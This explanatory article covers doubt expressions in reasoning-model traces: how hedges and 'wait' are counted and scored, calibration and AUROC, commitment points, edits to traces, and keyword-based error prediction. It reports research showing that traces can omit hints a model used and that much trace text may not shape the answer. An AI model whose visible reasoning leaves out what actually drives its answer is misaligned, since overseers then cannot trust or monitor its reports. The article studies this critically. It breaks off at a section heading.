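# Doubt in AI Reasoning Traces and Confidence in Final Answers

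## What is a reasoning trace, and how can doubt in it be measured?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text before it answers. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or trace (also "thinking" or "chain of thought"). The text that follows, which the model addresses to the user, is the final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. Traces are often full of expressions such as "wait", "maybe" and "I'm not sure", which are usually much less frequent in final answers.

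*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) prints part of a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 counts the ways eight people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas all want to sit together. Rotations of the same seating count once. The model first treats the three friends as a single block. That leaves six units, which can be arranged around the table in 5! = 120 ways. Multiplying by the 3! = 6 orders inside the block gives 720. The model then uses another method, fixing Pierre's seat and putting the other two on either side of him, and gets 240. It writes that this differs from 720, followed by the question of which is correct. Many passes later it is still repeating that question and has produced a third candidate, 480.

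Now suppose that the final answer under this trace reads "There are 240 ways." A user who saw only that sentence would have no idea that the model had also reached 720, or that 720 is right. (The second method counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three.)

### How the trace and the answer come about

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. A reasoning model writes its trace first, inside a pair of tags, and its answer after the closing tag. The whole trace is therefore in the model's context when it generates the answer, but the answer need not repeat what the trace contains. Some commercial providers show users only a condensed version of the trace, called a thought summary.

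Marjanović and colleagues describe a fairly regular structure in DeepSeek-R1's traces. The model restates the problem, makes one long pass to an interim answer, and then reconsiders that answer in a series of mostly shorter passes, often opening with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Finally, it settles on a result.

Developers get this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, a program checks each final answer against the known solution, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) define the correctness score as 1 if the text in the answer span passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. That score doesn't depend on the wording of the trace, although their own method departs from the usual practice by adding two rewards for the quality of the trace.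 Under the usual rule, a trace with forty expressions of doubt and a trace with none earn the same reward if both end in 720.

The answer format can prevent a model from expressing doubt. For example, Salimi and colleagues use a training task that accepts only the exact word TRUE or FALSE, so "probably true" would score zero.

### Four quantities that can all differ

An evaluator who wants to gauge confidence in the answer "There are 240 ways" could measure at least four things, and they give different results in this case.

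Decisiveness is how certain a passage sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring scheme that gives "The answer is 100." a 1.0, so the seating answer would also get about 1.0.

Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) prompt each model to put a percentage beside its final answer, then divide that percentage by 100, so 90% becomes 0.9. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, so it is not a direct measurement of the model's internal state.

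Internal confidence is an estimate of the model's certainty that doesn't rely on the words it uses to express certainty or doubt. The simplest way to get one is to run the puzzle ten times and count how often each answer appears. If six runs end in 240, internal confidence in 240 is 0.6.

Accuracy is whether the answer is right, and 240 is wrong, so 0.

That gives one short sentence scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. One score can change without the others changing. If the model had written "probably 240", the decisiveness score would have dropped, but the answer would have been just as wrong.

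Internal confidence is the slipperiest of the four, because there are several ways to estimate it. Gani and colleagues use three:

- **Token probabilities.** At each position they look at the five likeliest next tokens. If one of them takes nearly all the probability, the others are very unlikely, and the score is high.
- **Hidden states.** These are the arrays of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The method uses them to work out which parts of one step bear on the next, weights the token probabilities accordingly, and mixes in the confidence carried over from earlier steps.
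- **Repeated sampling.** They restart the model from a given point in the trace ten times and have another model judge how many of the continuations agree with the original step.

On the same set of competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average confidence was 0.91 when measured by token probabilities, 0.76 by hidden states and 0.73 by sampling. Some of that spread probably comes from how the scores are scaled. The token score has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8, a number they chose from the range seen in early experiments, and cap the result at 1. A claim about "the model's internal confidence" therefore needs to specify the method used to measure it.

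### Counting and scoring words of doubt

The easiest way to measure doubt in a text is to search it for words on a list. Researchers call these words doubt markers, hedges or hesitation words, and most of the work is deciding which ones to include. *TrigReason* (2026) starts from 960 traces by two small models. A larger model picked out the steps that showed hesitation or stagnation, then the researchers collected the frequent phrases and manually selected those that consistently convey hesitation in context.

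Pandey and colleagues build a separate list for each model, arguing that models phrase uncertainty differently and a fixed list will miss some of it. They take 90 traces per model, keep phrases of one to three words that occur in at least nine of them, and sort these phrases by whether their meaning is closer to a group of hedging words or a group of checking words. They drop phrases that fall in between.

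Even a good list of hedge words produces false matches. A search for the verb "may" also finds the month of May, and it finds the "may" in "maybe" unless it matches only whole words. One remedy for the confusion with the month is to label each word with its part of speech. In *You should probably read this*, Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) improved the detection of hedges in Wikipedia text by giving their model these labels along with the words.

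"But" and "wait" are harder to use as signs of doubt because they have other uses. For example, "n is even but not divisible by four" expresses no doubt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore checks only the first three words of each sentence, where "wait" or "but" is more likely to introduce a reconsideration. This method misses reconsiderations that start later in a sentence, such as "this gives 240, but wait".

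Quoted text is also a problem, because traces contain a lot of it. In another trace that Marjanović and colleagues print, about the fibre needed for a robe, the model copies the key sentence of the question twice. If a question is about how long a passenger has to wait for a train, every copy adds a "wait" that doesn't express doubt.

A trace may run to thousands of words and an answer to fifty, so raw counts of doubt markers will nearly always make the trace look more doubtful. Researchers therefore often report a rate per hundred or per thousand words. A trace of 8,000 words with 40 markers has 5 per thousand, while a 50-word answer with a single "probably" has 20. The rate makes texts of different lengths comparable, but one word can change it a lot in a short text, and it ignores position. One "I'm still not sure" in the last line of a long trace barely changes the rate, though it may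 matter more than all the other markers together. A rate is also unreliable if the list of markers is poor. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports densities per hundred words and warns that its list of emphatic words may be unreliable, because "so", "right" and "well" have many other uses.

The main alternative is to have a second language model, which researchers call a judge, read the text. A judge can, at least in principle, distinguish the verb "may" from the month. Gani and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instructions and scored example sentences, then ask it for a decisiveness score. In their examples, a sentence saying that someone was "probably born in Épinal" scores 0.689, and one saying the odds are "about even" scores 0.506.

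They also compared the judge's ratings with human ratings. The correlation was 0.88 for short sentences with standard hedging phrases and 0.63 for longer passages, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. They acknowledge that the judge may have its own biases.

Decisiveness scores depend on the judge's instructions as much as on the judge. This prompt instructs Gemini to give the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question, and one of its examples scores "not enough information" at 1.0. That is defensible as a rating of tone, but it counts a model that openly declines to answer as fully decisive. A high decisiveness score therefore does not by itself show that doubt has disappeared.

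A judge can count uncertainty markers in a trace instead of scoring it. Salimi and colleagues have Gemini 3 Flash list every marker, following written rules about what qualifies. "Might", "I think" and "typically" count, but "high risk" doesn't because it describes the situation, not the writer's certainty. They count admissions of error, such as "Wait, that's wrong", separately as backtracking. They didn't use the marker count as a training reward because a model could raise it just by hedging more.

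People also find this difficult. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters coded answers as hedged, qualified or assertive. Their first attempt reached a kappa of only 0.498, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed completely. This shows that they had settled on the same rule, though the rule could still be wrong. Under it, "likely" makes an answer qualified but not hedged, and a plain statement with no qualifying word also counts as qualified. Gani and colleagues would score that same plain statement at or near 1.0. Figures for "how much models hedge" can't be compared across studies without checking what each study counted.

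### Calibration and AUROC

There are two ways to judge a confidence score, whether it comes from words, a percentage or internal signals.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives 80% confidence each time. If eight answers are right, it is calibrated on this set. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. (Ten questions are far too few in practice. A model that is truly right 80% of the time will get exactly eight out of ten in only about 30% of such tests.)

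But a calibrated model can still be useless for spotting mistakes. If it gives 80% confidence to each of ten answers and gets eight right, its scores don't show which two are wrong. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

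For example, a model might give three right answers, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model that wrote 80% every time gets 0.5 because all its pairs are ties.

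AUROC depends only on the ranking. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83, although the model's stated confidence in its best answer is then only 9%. This makes AUROC useful for words of doubt, because a count of "maybe" can rank answers from least to most hesitant even though it isn't a probability and can't be calibrated as it stands.

Faithful calibration asks something else again: does the wording match the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right? Gani and colleagues score each step of a trace as

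F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is decisiveness and C is internal confidence, and then average over the steps. The same formula works on a single sentence. "There are 240 ways", with D = 1.0 and C = 0.6, gets 0.6. "There are probably 240 ways", with D at roughly 0.69, gets about 0.91. The second is the more honest sentence. It is also still wrong.

### Resolved and unresolved doubt

A final answer shouldn't repeat every "maybe" in the trace. In the robe problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the task is to find the total. DeepSeek-R1 writes that it isn't very confident with such problems, gets 3, raises the possibility that "half that much" refers to something else, then rereads the question and gets 3 again each time. The final answer rightly gives 3 with no qualification, because the trace resolved the doubt by checking and a user gains nothing from hearing about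 it.

The seating trace, by contrast, would leave its doubt unresolved if it stopped with 720, 240 and 480 all still possible. An unqualified "There are 240 ways" would then mislead the reader. Even the correct answer, "There are 720 ways", would be misleading in a sense, because the reader would take an unresolved question as settled.

None of the counting methods above separates the two cases. Both traces contain "wait" and "alternatively", and a count of such words doesn't show whether the model went on to settle the doubt. Pandey and colleagues try to get at the difference with a ratio:

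hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

The score is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checks; adding one prevents division by zero. Hedges are phrases like "maybe" and "not sure", and checks are phrases like "let me check" and "substitute back". A trace with six hedges scores 1 if it has five checks and 6 if it has none. The higher score suggests that the model expressed doubts without trying to resolve them.

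The ratio is a neat idea and easy to compute, but it counts checks regardless of their results. The checks in the robe trace agree, while those in the seating trace produce three different numbers. Each further check in the seating trace would lower the ratio without making the answer any more settled. To tell resolved from unresolved doubt with any confidence, we have to follow the candidate answers through the trace and see whether they converge. Even if they do, the final answer may be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every check.

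## Why do models write "wait", and does it mean they are reconsidering?

A model can learn to write "wait" because the word tends to appear in successful attempts, or because the model learned by copying text that often contains the word. A model that learns by copying may pick up the word without the checking that originally went with it.

### Where the habit comes from

DeepSeek's developers reported the first kind of learning in early 2025. They trained a preliminary version of DeepSeek-R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and gave it no example traces to imitate. Its traces grew longer during training. In some of them the model wrote "wait", re-evaluated an earlier step and continued differently, which the developers called an "aha moment". They hadn't rewarded the word itself. But if attempts that stop to recheck a step succeed more often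 than attempts that don't, training makes the phrases that introduce a recheck more likely too. (The model has to write "wait" occasionally to begin with, which is no surprise after training on human text.)

This kind of training does little to discourage repeated checking. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for the final answer usually favours text that is relevant and well supported, but not text that is brief or clear. Unless developers penalise length, a "wait" that changes nothing does not reduce the model's reward.

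Researchers soon began to insert the word themselves. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made a model called s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 example traces. When s1 was about to end its trace, their program blocked the ending and added "Wait", and the model went on reasoning. They called this budget forcing. A "Wait" inserted by a program is not evidence that the model has doubts, although the text after it may still contain a real check.

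Many smaller reasoning models learned to write "wait" from the traces of larger ones. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, R1-32B, learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1, a successor to s1, learned from about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) listed which words were more likely to start a paragraph of a reasoning trace in right attempts and which were more likely to in wrong ones. The lists were nearly the same for distilled DeepSeek models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They differed more between R1-32B and QwQ-32B, which probably started from the same base model but were trained differently. How a model uses these words therefore seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

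### Training on traces makes models sound less sure

In June 2026, Gani and colleagues at Yale published the most direct test of whether a model that learns from traces also becomes less certain. They compared each of two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Because the traces covered only mathematics and science, the comparison uses AIME, a mathematics competition, and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

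Each step's score is 1 − |D − C|, the faithful calibration formula, where D is decisiveness and C is confidence. A step with decisiveness of 0.46 and confidence of 0.89 therefore scores 0.57. The table gives average values before and after the fine-tuning.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
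| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |

On SuperGPQA, Llama sounded much less sure after the tuning, although both measures of its confidence rose. Its typical output also grew from about 800 tokens to 7,300. Gani and colleagues conclude that the tuning makes models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect their internal uncertainty.

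The results for Qwen are less clear. Its token-based confidence fell by about 0.09 on both sets of questions, so some of the new caution may have been warranted, but its decisiveness fell much more (by 0.22 and 0.38). The comparison also leaves out the third measure of confidence, repeated sampling.

Another problem with the "before" figures is that a chat model has no separate trace, so the researchers' procedure scores its whole output. The table therefore compares working notes with prose written for a user. People also write more tentatively in a notebook than in a report, and we wouldn't conclude that the doubts in the notebook are fake.

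Learning from another model's traces doesn't always widen the gap between a model's wording and its token-based confidence. Qwen3-8B, which is already a reasoning model, used hesitant wording despite very high token-based confidence. A model with the same base that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces sounded more decisive and had lower token-based confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, this second model scored 0.785 for faithful calibration, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3-8B.

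### Why the measures of confidence disagree

The full study covers seven models: the four above, the full DeepSeek-R1, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of it, and QwQ-32B. The questions come from AIME, SuperGPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (the expert questions just mentioned), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories).

To score a model on a set of questions, Gani and colleagues sort its traces by confidence, divide them into groups of equal size and average the scores. They give more weight to groups that span a wider range of confidence, so that one very common confidence level doesn't dominate the result. On average, the distilled DeepSeek model scored as more faithful than QwQ-32B with the hidden-state measure (0.77 versus 0.73) and token probabilities (0.78 versus 0.76), but slightly less faithful with sampling (0.66 versus 0.67).

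These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well even when its wording carries no information about its confidence. Suppose a model's decisiveness is 0.7 at every step while its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The average gap is 0.1, so the model scores 0.9.

Whether the traces sound too doubtful also depends on how confidence is measured. With hidden states, confidence was higher than decisiveness in 65% of cases and lower in 27%. With token probabilities, the figures were 54% and 31%, and with sampling they were 46% and 45%. The hidden-state results therefore support the claim that models sound less sure than they are, but the sampling results do not.

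The hidden-state method understates brief moments of doubt because it gives the current step a weight of only 0.4 and carries over the rest from earlier steps. If confidence has been 0.9 and the current step gets 0.5, the method reports 0.74.

Sampling measures whether the model would write something consistent with the same step again. In one MuSR question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B wrote three steps, chose the wrong place and got a sampling confidence of 1.0. The distilled DeepSeek model wrote 147 steps, chose the right place and got 0.535. A long exploration can go many ways, even when it ends well. (The judge that decided whether samples agreed was also a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, though the researchers found that it did about as well as Gemini.)

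Token probabilities follow the wording most closely. Their correlation with decisiveness across traces was 0.63, compared with 0.10 for sampling. But they measure how predictable the next words are, and a model trained on thousands of traces may assign a high probability to "Wait, let me double-check" even when it is quite uncertain about the answer. The hidden-state method has the same problem because it is also built on token probabilities.

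The matched comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning on traces changes a model's tone much more than it changes these measures. Prompts that ask for honest hedging barely changed the faithfulness scores. The comparison doesn't show that a model is confident in its answer when it writes "wait". To measure that confidence, researchers have to look at the answer itself.

### Finding the point where the answer settles

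One way to do this is to interrupt the model. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn, closed the thinking section and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model then had to answer from what it had written so far. In the round-table puzzle, cutting the trace after the first method would probably produce 720, and cutting it after the second might produce 240.

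For each cut, they recorded the answer and a measure of its probability. They then identified the sentence that raised this probability the most, which they call the commitment boundary. In traces by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The answer's probability tends to jump at one sentence rather than rise gradually.

This often happens early. A 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the questions. The probability then stayed high in every trace the researchers analysed, but expressions of hedging and rechecking were still frequent after the boundary.

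Real reconsideration often occurred before the boundary. In a good share of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, the model dropped an answer that it would have given, with an average probability of 0.69, if interrupted earlier. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306).

The researchers also tested whether the text on each side of the boundary affects the answer. They took gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems and changed some numbers by up to five. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. They call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without shaping it.

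That word overstates these results. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no intact text to recover from. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the later text can still affect the answer.

A model may really be checking its work even if its answer doesn't change. If you add up a bill twice and get the same total, the second addition was still a check. The researchers warn against treating the later text as useless, and suggest that it may, for example, adjust the model's internal confidence. Their sample is also selective, because they left out questions the model could answer correctly without a trace, and traces that raised its confidence in the answer by less than 0.5.

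Boppana and colleagues found that on easy questions, a model's hidden states can already contain its final answer before it starts writing. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes those hidden states as input, to predict which of four options the model would choose. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before the model had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's prediction.

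This was common on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose as DeepSeek-R1's trace went on, so the trace probably helped the model reach its answer. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, whereas the commitment-boundary researchers found that model family mattered more. Both could be right, because they studied mostly different models and questions.

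### Rethinking before the jump and rechecking after it

Hwang and colleagues used similar interruptions to sort the "waits". They tracked the probability of the correct answer through each trace and found that it often jumps suddenly. To locate the jump, they compared the average of the four measurements before each point with the average of the four after it, and picked the point where the average rose most.

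They call every "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and every "wait" after it a "recall". A rethink typically introduces an objection or a new idea, as in "Wait, but in this case", while a recall typically introduces a recheck, as in "Wait, but let me double-check".

They then compared R1-32B with s1.1, which is the same size and also learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, but from about 1,000 instead of 800,000. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote about one and a half times as many "waits" as R1-32B, but they were less productive. The researchers measured the largest rise in the probability of the correct answer within 384 tokens of each "wait", and a rise of more than 80% was about four times as common in R1-32B. After the jump, the two models wrote "wait" about equally often.

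This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that a model can learn to write "wait" from very few examples but needs many more to learn when a second look is worthwhile. The labels depend only on position, so a "wait" before the jump counts as rethinking even if the next sentence repeats the last one. The jump might also have happened without the word. Hwang and colleagues say that their analyses are correlational, and that establishing what individual "waits" do would require intervening on them.

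### What happens when researchers edit the trace

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did intervene, though on the text before the "wait". They collected 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all their open models could solve. They edited each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and let the model continue eight times.

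One example problem asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is N, then 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N = 64.

A model can write "wait" when it rejects a step or when it checks a step and finds it correct. The researchers inserted into a distilled DeepSeek model's trace the false statement that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the relationship in the problem. In another run they inserted a correct step, that the new number is 500 plus the original. The model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried it with 23 and carried on.

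To see how general this was, the researchers had a language model label each of the 20 sentences after an edit as doubtful or not. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences were doubtful. The share rose after six of the seven kinds of edit. It rose least after a correct step by another model, and more after random characters, a passage from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a false fact or the start of a trace on another topic. The share returned to normal within about five sentences. Some sentences were wrongly labelled doubtful, since one of the larger groups with that label contained plain mathematics such as "If m = n, then gcd(m, n) = m".

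Most models recovered well. In a further test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, and QwQ-32B still got 99.1% right. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five.

In the seventh edit, another model paraphrased the trace up to that point, with instructions to keep all its content. The share of doubtful sentences dropped to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and stayed low, at 7.6%, when the original model continued. Accuracy generally remained high but fell more consistently than after any other edit. Seven of nine models wrote shorter traces.

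Von Recum and colleagues take this as a sign that models lose a means of correcting themselves when they stop expressing doubt. That may be right, but the paraphrase changed other things too. They had GPT-5.1 compare samples of the original and reworded traces, and it rated 7% of those in mathematics and 8% of those in logic as not equivalent. A classifier using hidden states could also tell reworded traces from the model's own with 99.6% accuracy. The model may simply work less well from text in an unfamiliar style. Deleting only the doubtful phrases would have been more informative.

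They did try the reverse, adding "Wait" after each edit to the logic traces. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations were right. For edits made 10% of the way through a trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of solved problems by 20.5 percentage points after a switch to another topic, 3 points after a paraphrase, and about 1 point after a wrong step or a false fact. So "Wait" can help a model return to the problem after its trace has gone off topic. It helped little with planted errors, partly because most models recovered from those without it.

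### Is "wait" only a matter of style?

Some researchers doubt that the wording of a trace reveals anything about how the model reached its answer. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) reports on a paper arguing that expressions like "hmm" and "but wait" look like human scratch work, but that the model needn't use them for the same purpose. NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes Pavel Izmailov, a professor there who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team. He thinks the chances that current training encourages faithful traces are "not very high".

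An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025 often comes up in this argument. Researchers put hints about the answer into questions and checked whether the traces mentioned them. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the experiment was about what traces leave out. It shows that a model could have a weak basis for its answer even when its trace expresses no doubt, but not that the doubts a model does write down are meaningless.

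Better evidence for the "style" view comes from the cases above in which the answer had already settled. Boppana and colleagues counted reconsiderations in DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, using a language model to find them. In the 215 traces where the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end, there were 1.5 reconsiderations per hundred steps, against 3.3 in the other traces. They conclude that such steps are genuine when they appear, but the counts show only that reconsiderations are about twice as common when the model is less certain. The model still writes some when its answer is settled throughout.

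The timing is even less consistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common just after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, as if the text reflected a change that had already happened. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. For the larger gpt-oss model, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed considerably with the window size and the size of shift the researchers looked for.

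Hwang and colleagues blocked the words that are more common in R1-32B's wrong attempts ("wait", "alternatively", "but", "if" and "in"), and its average accuracy on three sets of questions fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. Blocking the words that are more common in right attempts, such as "therefore", lowered accuracy by less than one point. This suggests that words like "wait" are more than decoration. They can be more common in wrong attempts and still help, just as people who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't, but can get worse without it.

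In s1.1, which was trained on 1,000 examples, blocking the words associated with wrong attempts didn't reduce accuracy, which went from 70.2% to 71.2%. Those words may well contribute little to that model's reasoning. The test is crude, since it also removes ordinary uses of "if" and "in", but it suggests that whether "wait" signals reconsideration differs between models, even when they learned the word from the same source.

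It also differs between traces by a single model. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a short piece of Python 3 code. It first reasoned as if the code were Python 2, and the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%. At step 38 the trace turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. A reader without a probe could have spotted this correction, because the answer in the text changed. In the "New World Order" trace, the model went through the options three times without changing its answer.

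## Do words of doubt in the trace predict a wrong answer?

On average, answers that follow a hesitant trace are wrong more often than answers that follow a confident one. Several groups have found this with different models, questions and ways of counting words of doubt. But the difference is smaller than a reader would expect from the wording, and much of it may come from hard questions, which produce both more doubt and more errors.

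### Which words go with errors

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (August 2025), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues examined traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet word by word. The traces came from the 4,428 mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, of which the models solved about 70%, and from 2,088 open-ended questions in Humanity's Last Exam, of which they got about 9% right.

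For each word, the researchers divided the model's accuracy when its trace contained that word by its average accuracy on the same problem set. A score of 1 means the model was right as often as usual when the word appeared. DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.5% of the Omni-MATH problems, and "guess" scored 0.42 on that set, so the model was right only about 30% of the time when its trace contained "guess".

| Word in the trace | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, Last Exam | Claude 3.7, Last Exam |
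|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The scores for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain because few of the answers were right. For example, the margin of error for "guess" in DeepSeek-R1's traces is ±0.29.

Ordinary hedges were a weaker sign of a wrong answer. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also measured the share of sentences in each trace that contained a standard hedge, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". On Omni-MATH, the correlation between this share and accuracy was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and the Claude result could easily be due to chance. Even a correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about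 6% of the variation in whether answers were right.

The list of hedges may be part of the problem. It includes "should", "would", "often" and "mainly", which people commonly use without expressing doubt. "Might" is also a natural way to introduce an idea that the model then tests, whereas "stuck" and "guess" usually describe an attempt that is going badly.

The researchers found almost no words that reliably go with right answers. Only "so" scored above average for both models on both sets, and that was probably chance. The other high scorers were words like "solve", "equation" and "substitute", which mostly indicate a mathematics question, and the models did slightly better than average on mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. Confident words are less useful for predicting accuracy because nearly every trace contains "so" or "therefore", including the wrong ones, and the accuracy of nearly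 all traces has to be close to the average. A word like "stuck" appears in fewer traces, so their accuracy can differ more from that of the rest.

Topic probably also affects which words are most associated with wrong answers. The top 25 include "positions", "combination", "constraints" and "four", which don't express doubt but are common in counting problems. Counting problems are part of discrete mathematics, the models' worst area on Omni-MATH (58% and 55% correct, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra).

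### A simple rule and its false alarms

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues then tried a simple keyword search. They flagged an answer as wrong if its trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to wrong answers: "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong Omni-MATH answers, this flagged 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones.

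In practice, right and wrong answers don't come in equal numbers. Of 1,000 typical Omni-MATH answers by these models, about 708 would be right and 292 wrong. The rule would flag about 219 of the right answers and 179 of the wrong ones, so 55% of the flagged answers would be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, so many answers are wrong that, by the same calculation, only about 14% of the answers the rule didn't flag would be right.

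These figures may also slightly overstate how well the rule works, because the researchers seem to have chosen the five words using all their data, including the answers on which they tested the rule.

### SELFDOUBT step by step

In April 2026, Pandey and colleagues released SELFDOUBT, which scores traces by the hedge-to-verify ratio described earlier, hedges / (checks + 1). It builds a list of hedges and a list of checks for each model in two stages.

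The first stage produces a few typical examples of each kind. The researchers asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are unsure and 50 they use when testing an answer. They kept words that came up in at least three runs for at least three models. They then used an embedding model, which turns text into arrays of numbers so that similar meanings get similar arrays, to rank the words by how close their arrays were to their group's average. The top ten hedges include "possibly", "maybe" and "seemingly", and the top ten checks include "recheck" and "verifying".

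The second stage sorts the common phrases in the model's own 90 sample traces, without any information about which answers were right. Each phrase gets a score:

score = similarity to the checking words − similarity to the hedging words

For Qwen3-14B, a phrase counts as a check if it scores above 0.15 and as a hedge if it scores below −0.15. A phrase with a similarity of 0.45 to the checking words and 0.70 to the hedging words scores 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25, so it counts as a hedge.

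Pandey and colleagues chose the cut-offs for each model by looking at how its scores were distributed, although they describe this as free of manual curation. When they varied all the cut-offs between 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, the AUROC of the ratio changed by up to 12.6 percentage points.

With the lists in place, scoring a trace takes only counting and a division:

- A trace with 6 hedges and 2 checks scores 6 / (2 + 1) = 2.
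- A trace with 6 hedges and 11 checks scores 6 / (11 + 1) = 0.5.
- A trace with no hedges scores 0, however many checks it contains.

The first two traces express doubt equally often, but the method treats the first as much riskier.

The full method also uses the model's stated confidence. Because the ratio and the percentage are on different scales, it first converts each to standard deviations from its average for that model and set of questions, then adds the two. Suppose the average ratio is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average stated confidence is 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A ratio of 2 is two standard deviations worse than average (−2), and a stated confidence of 90% is one better (+1). The total is −1, so the answer looks less reliable than average despite the model's stated confidence of 90%.

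### What SELFDOUBT found

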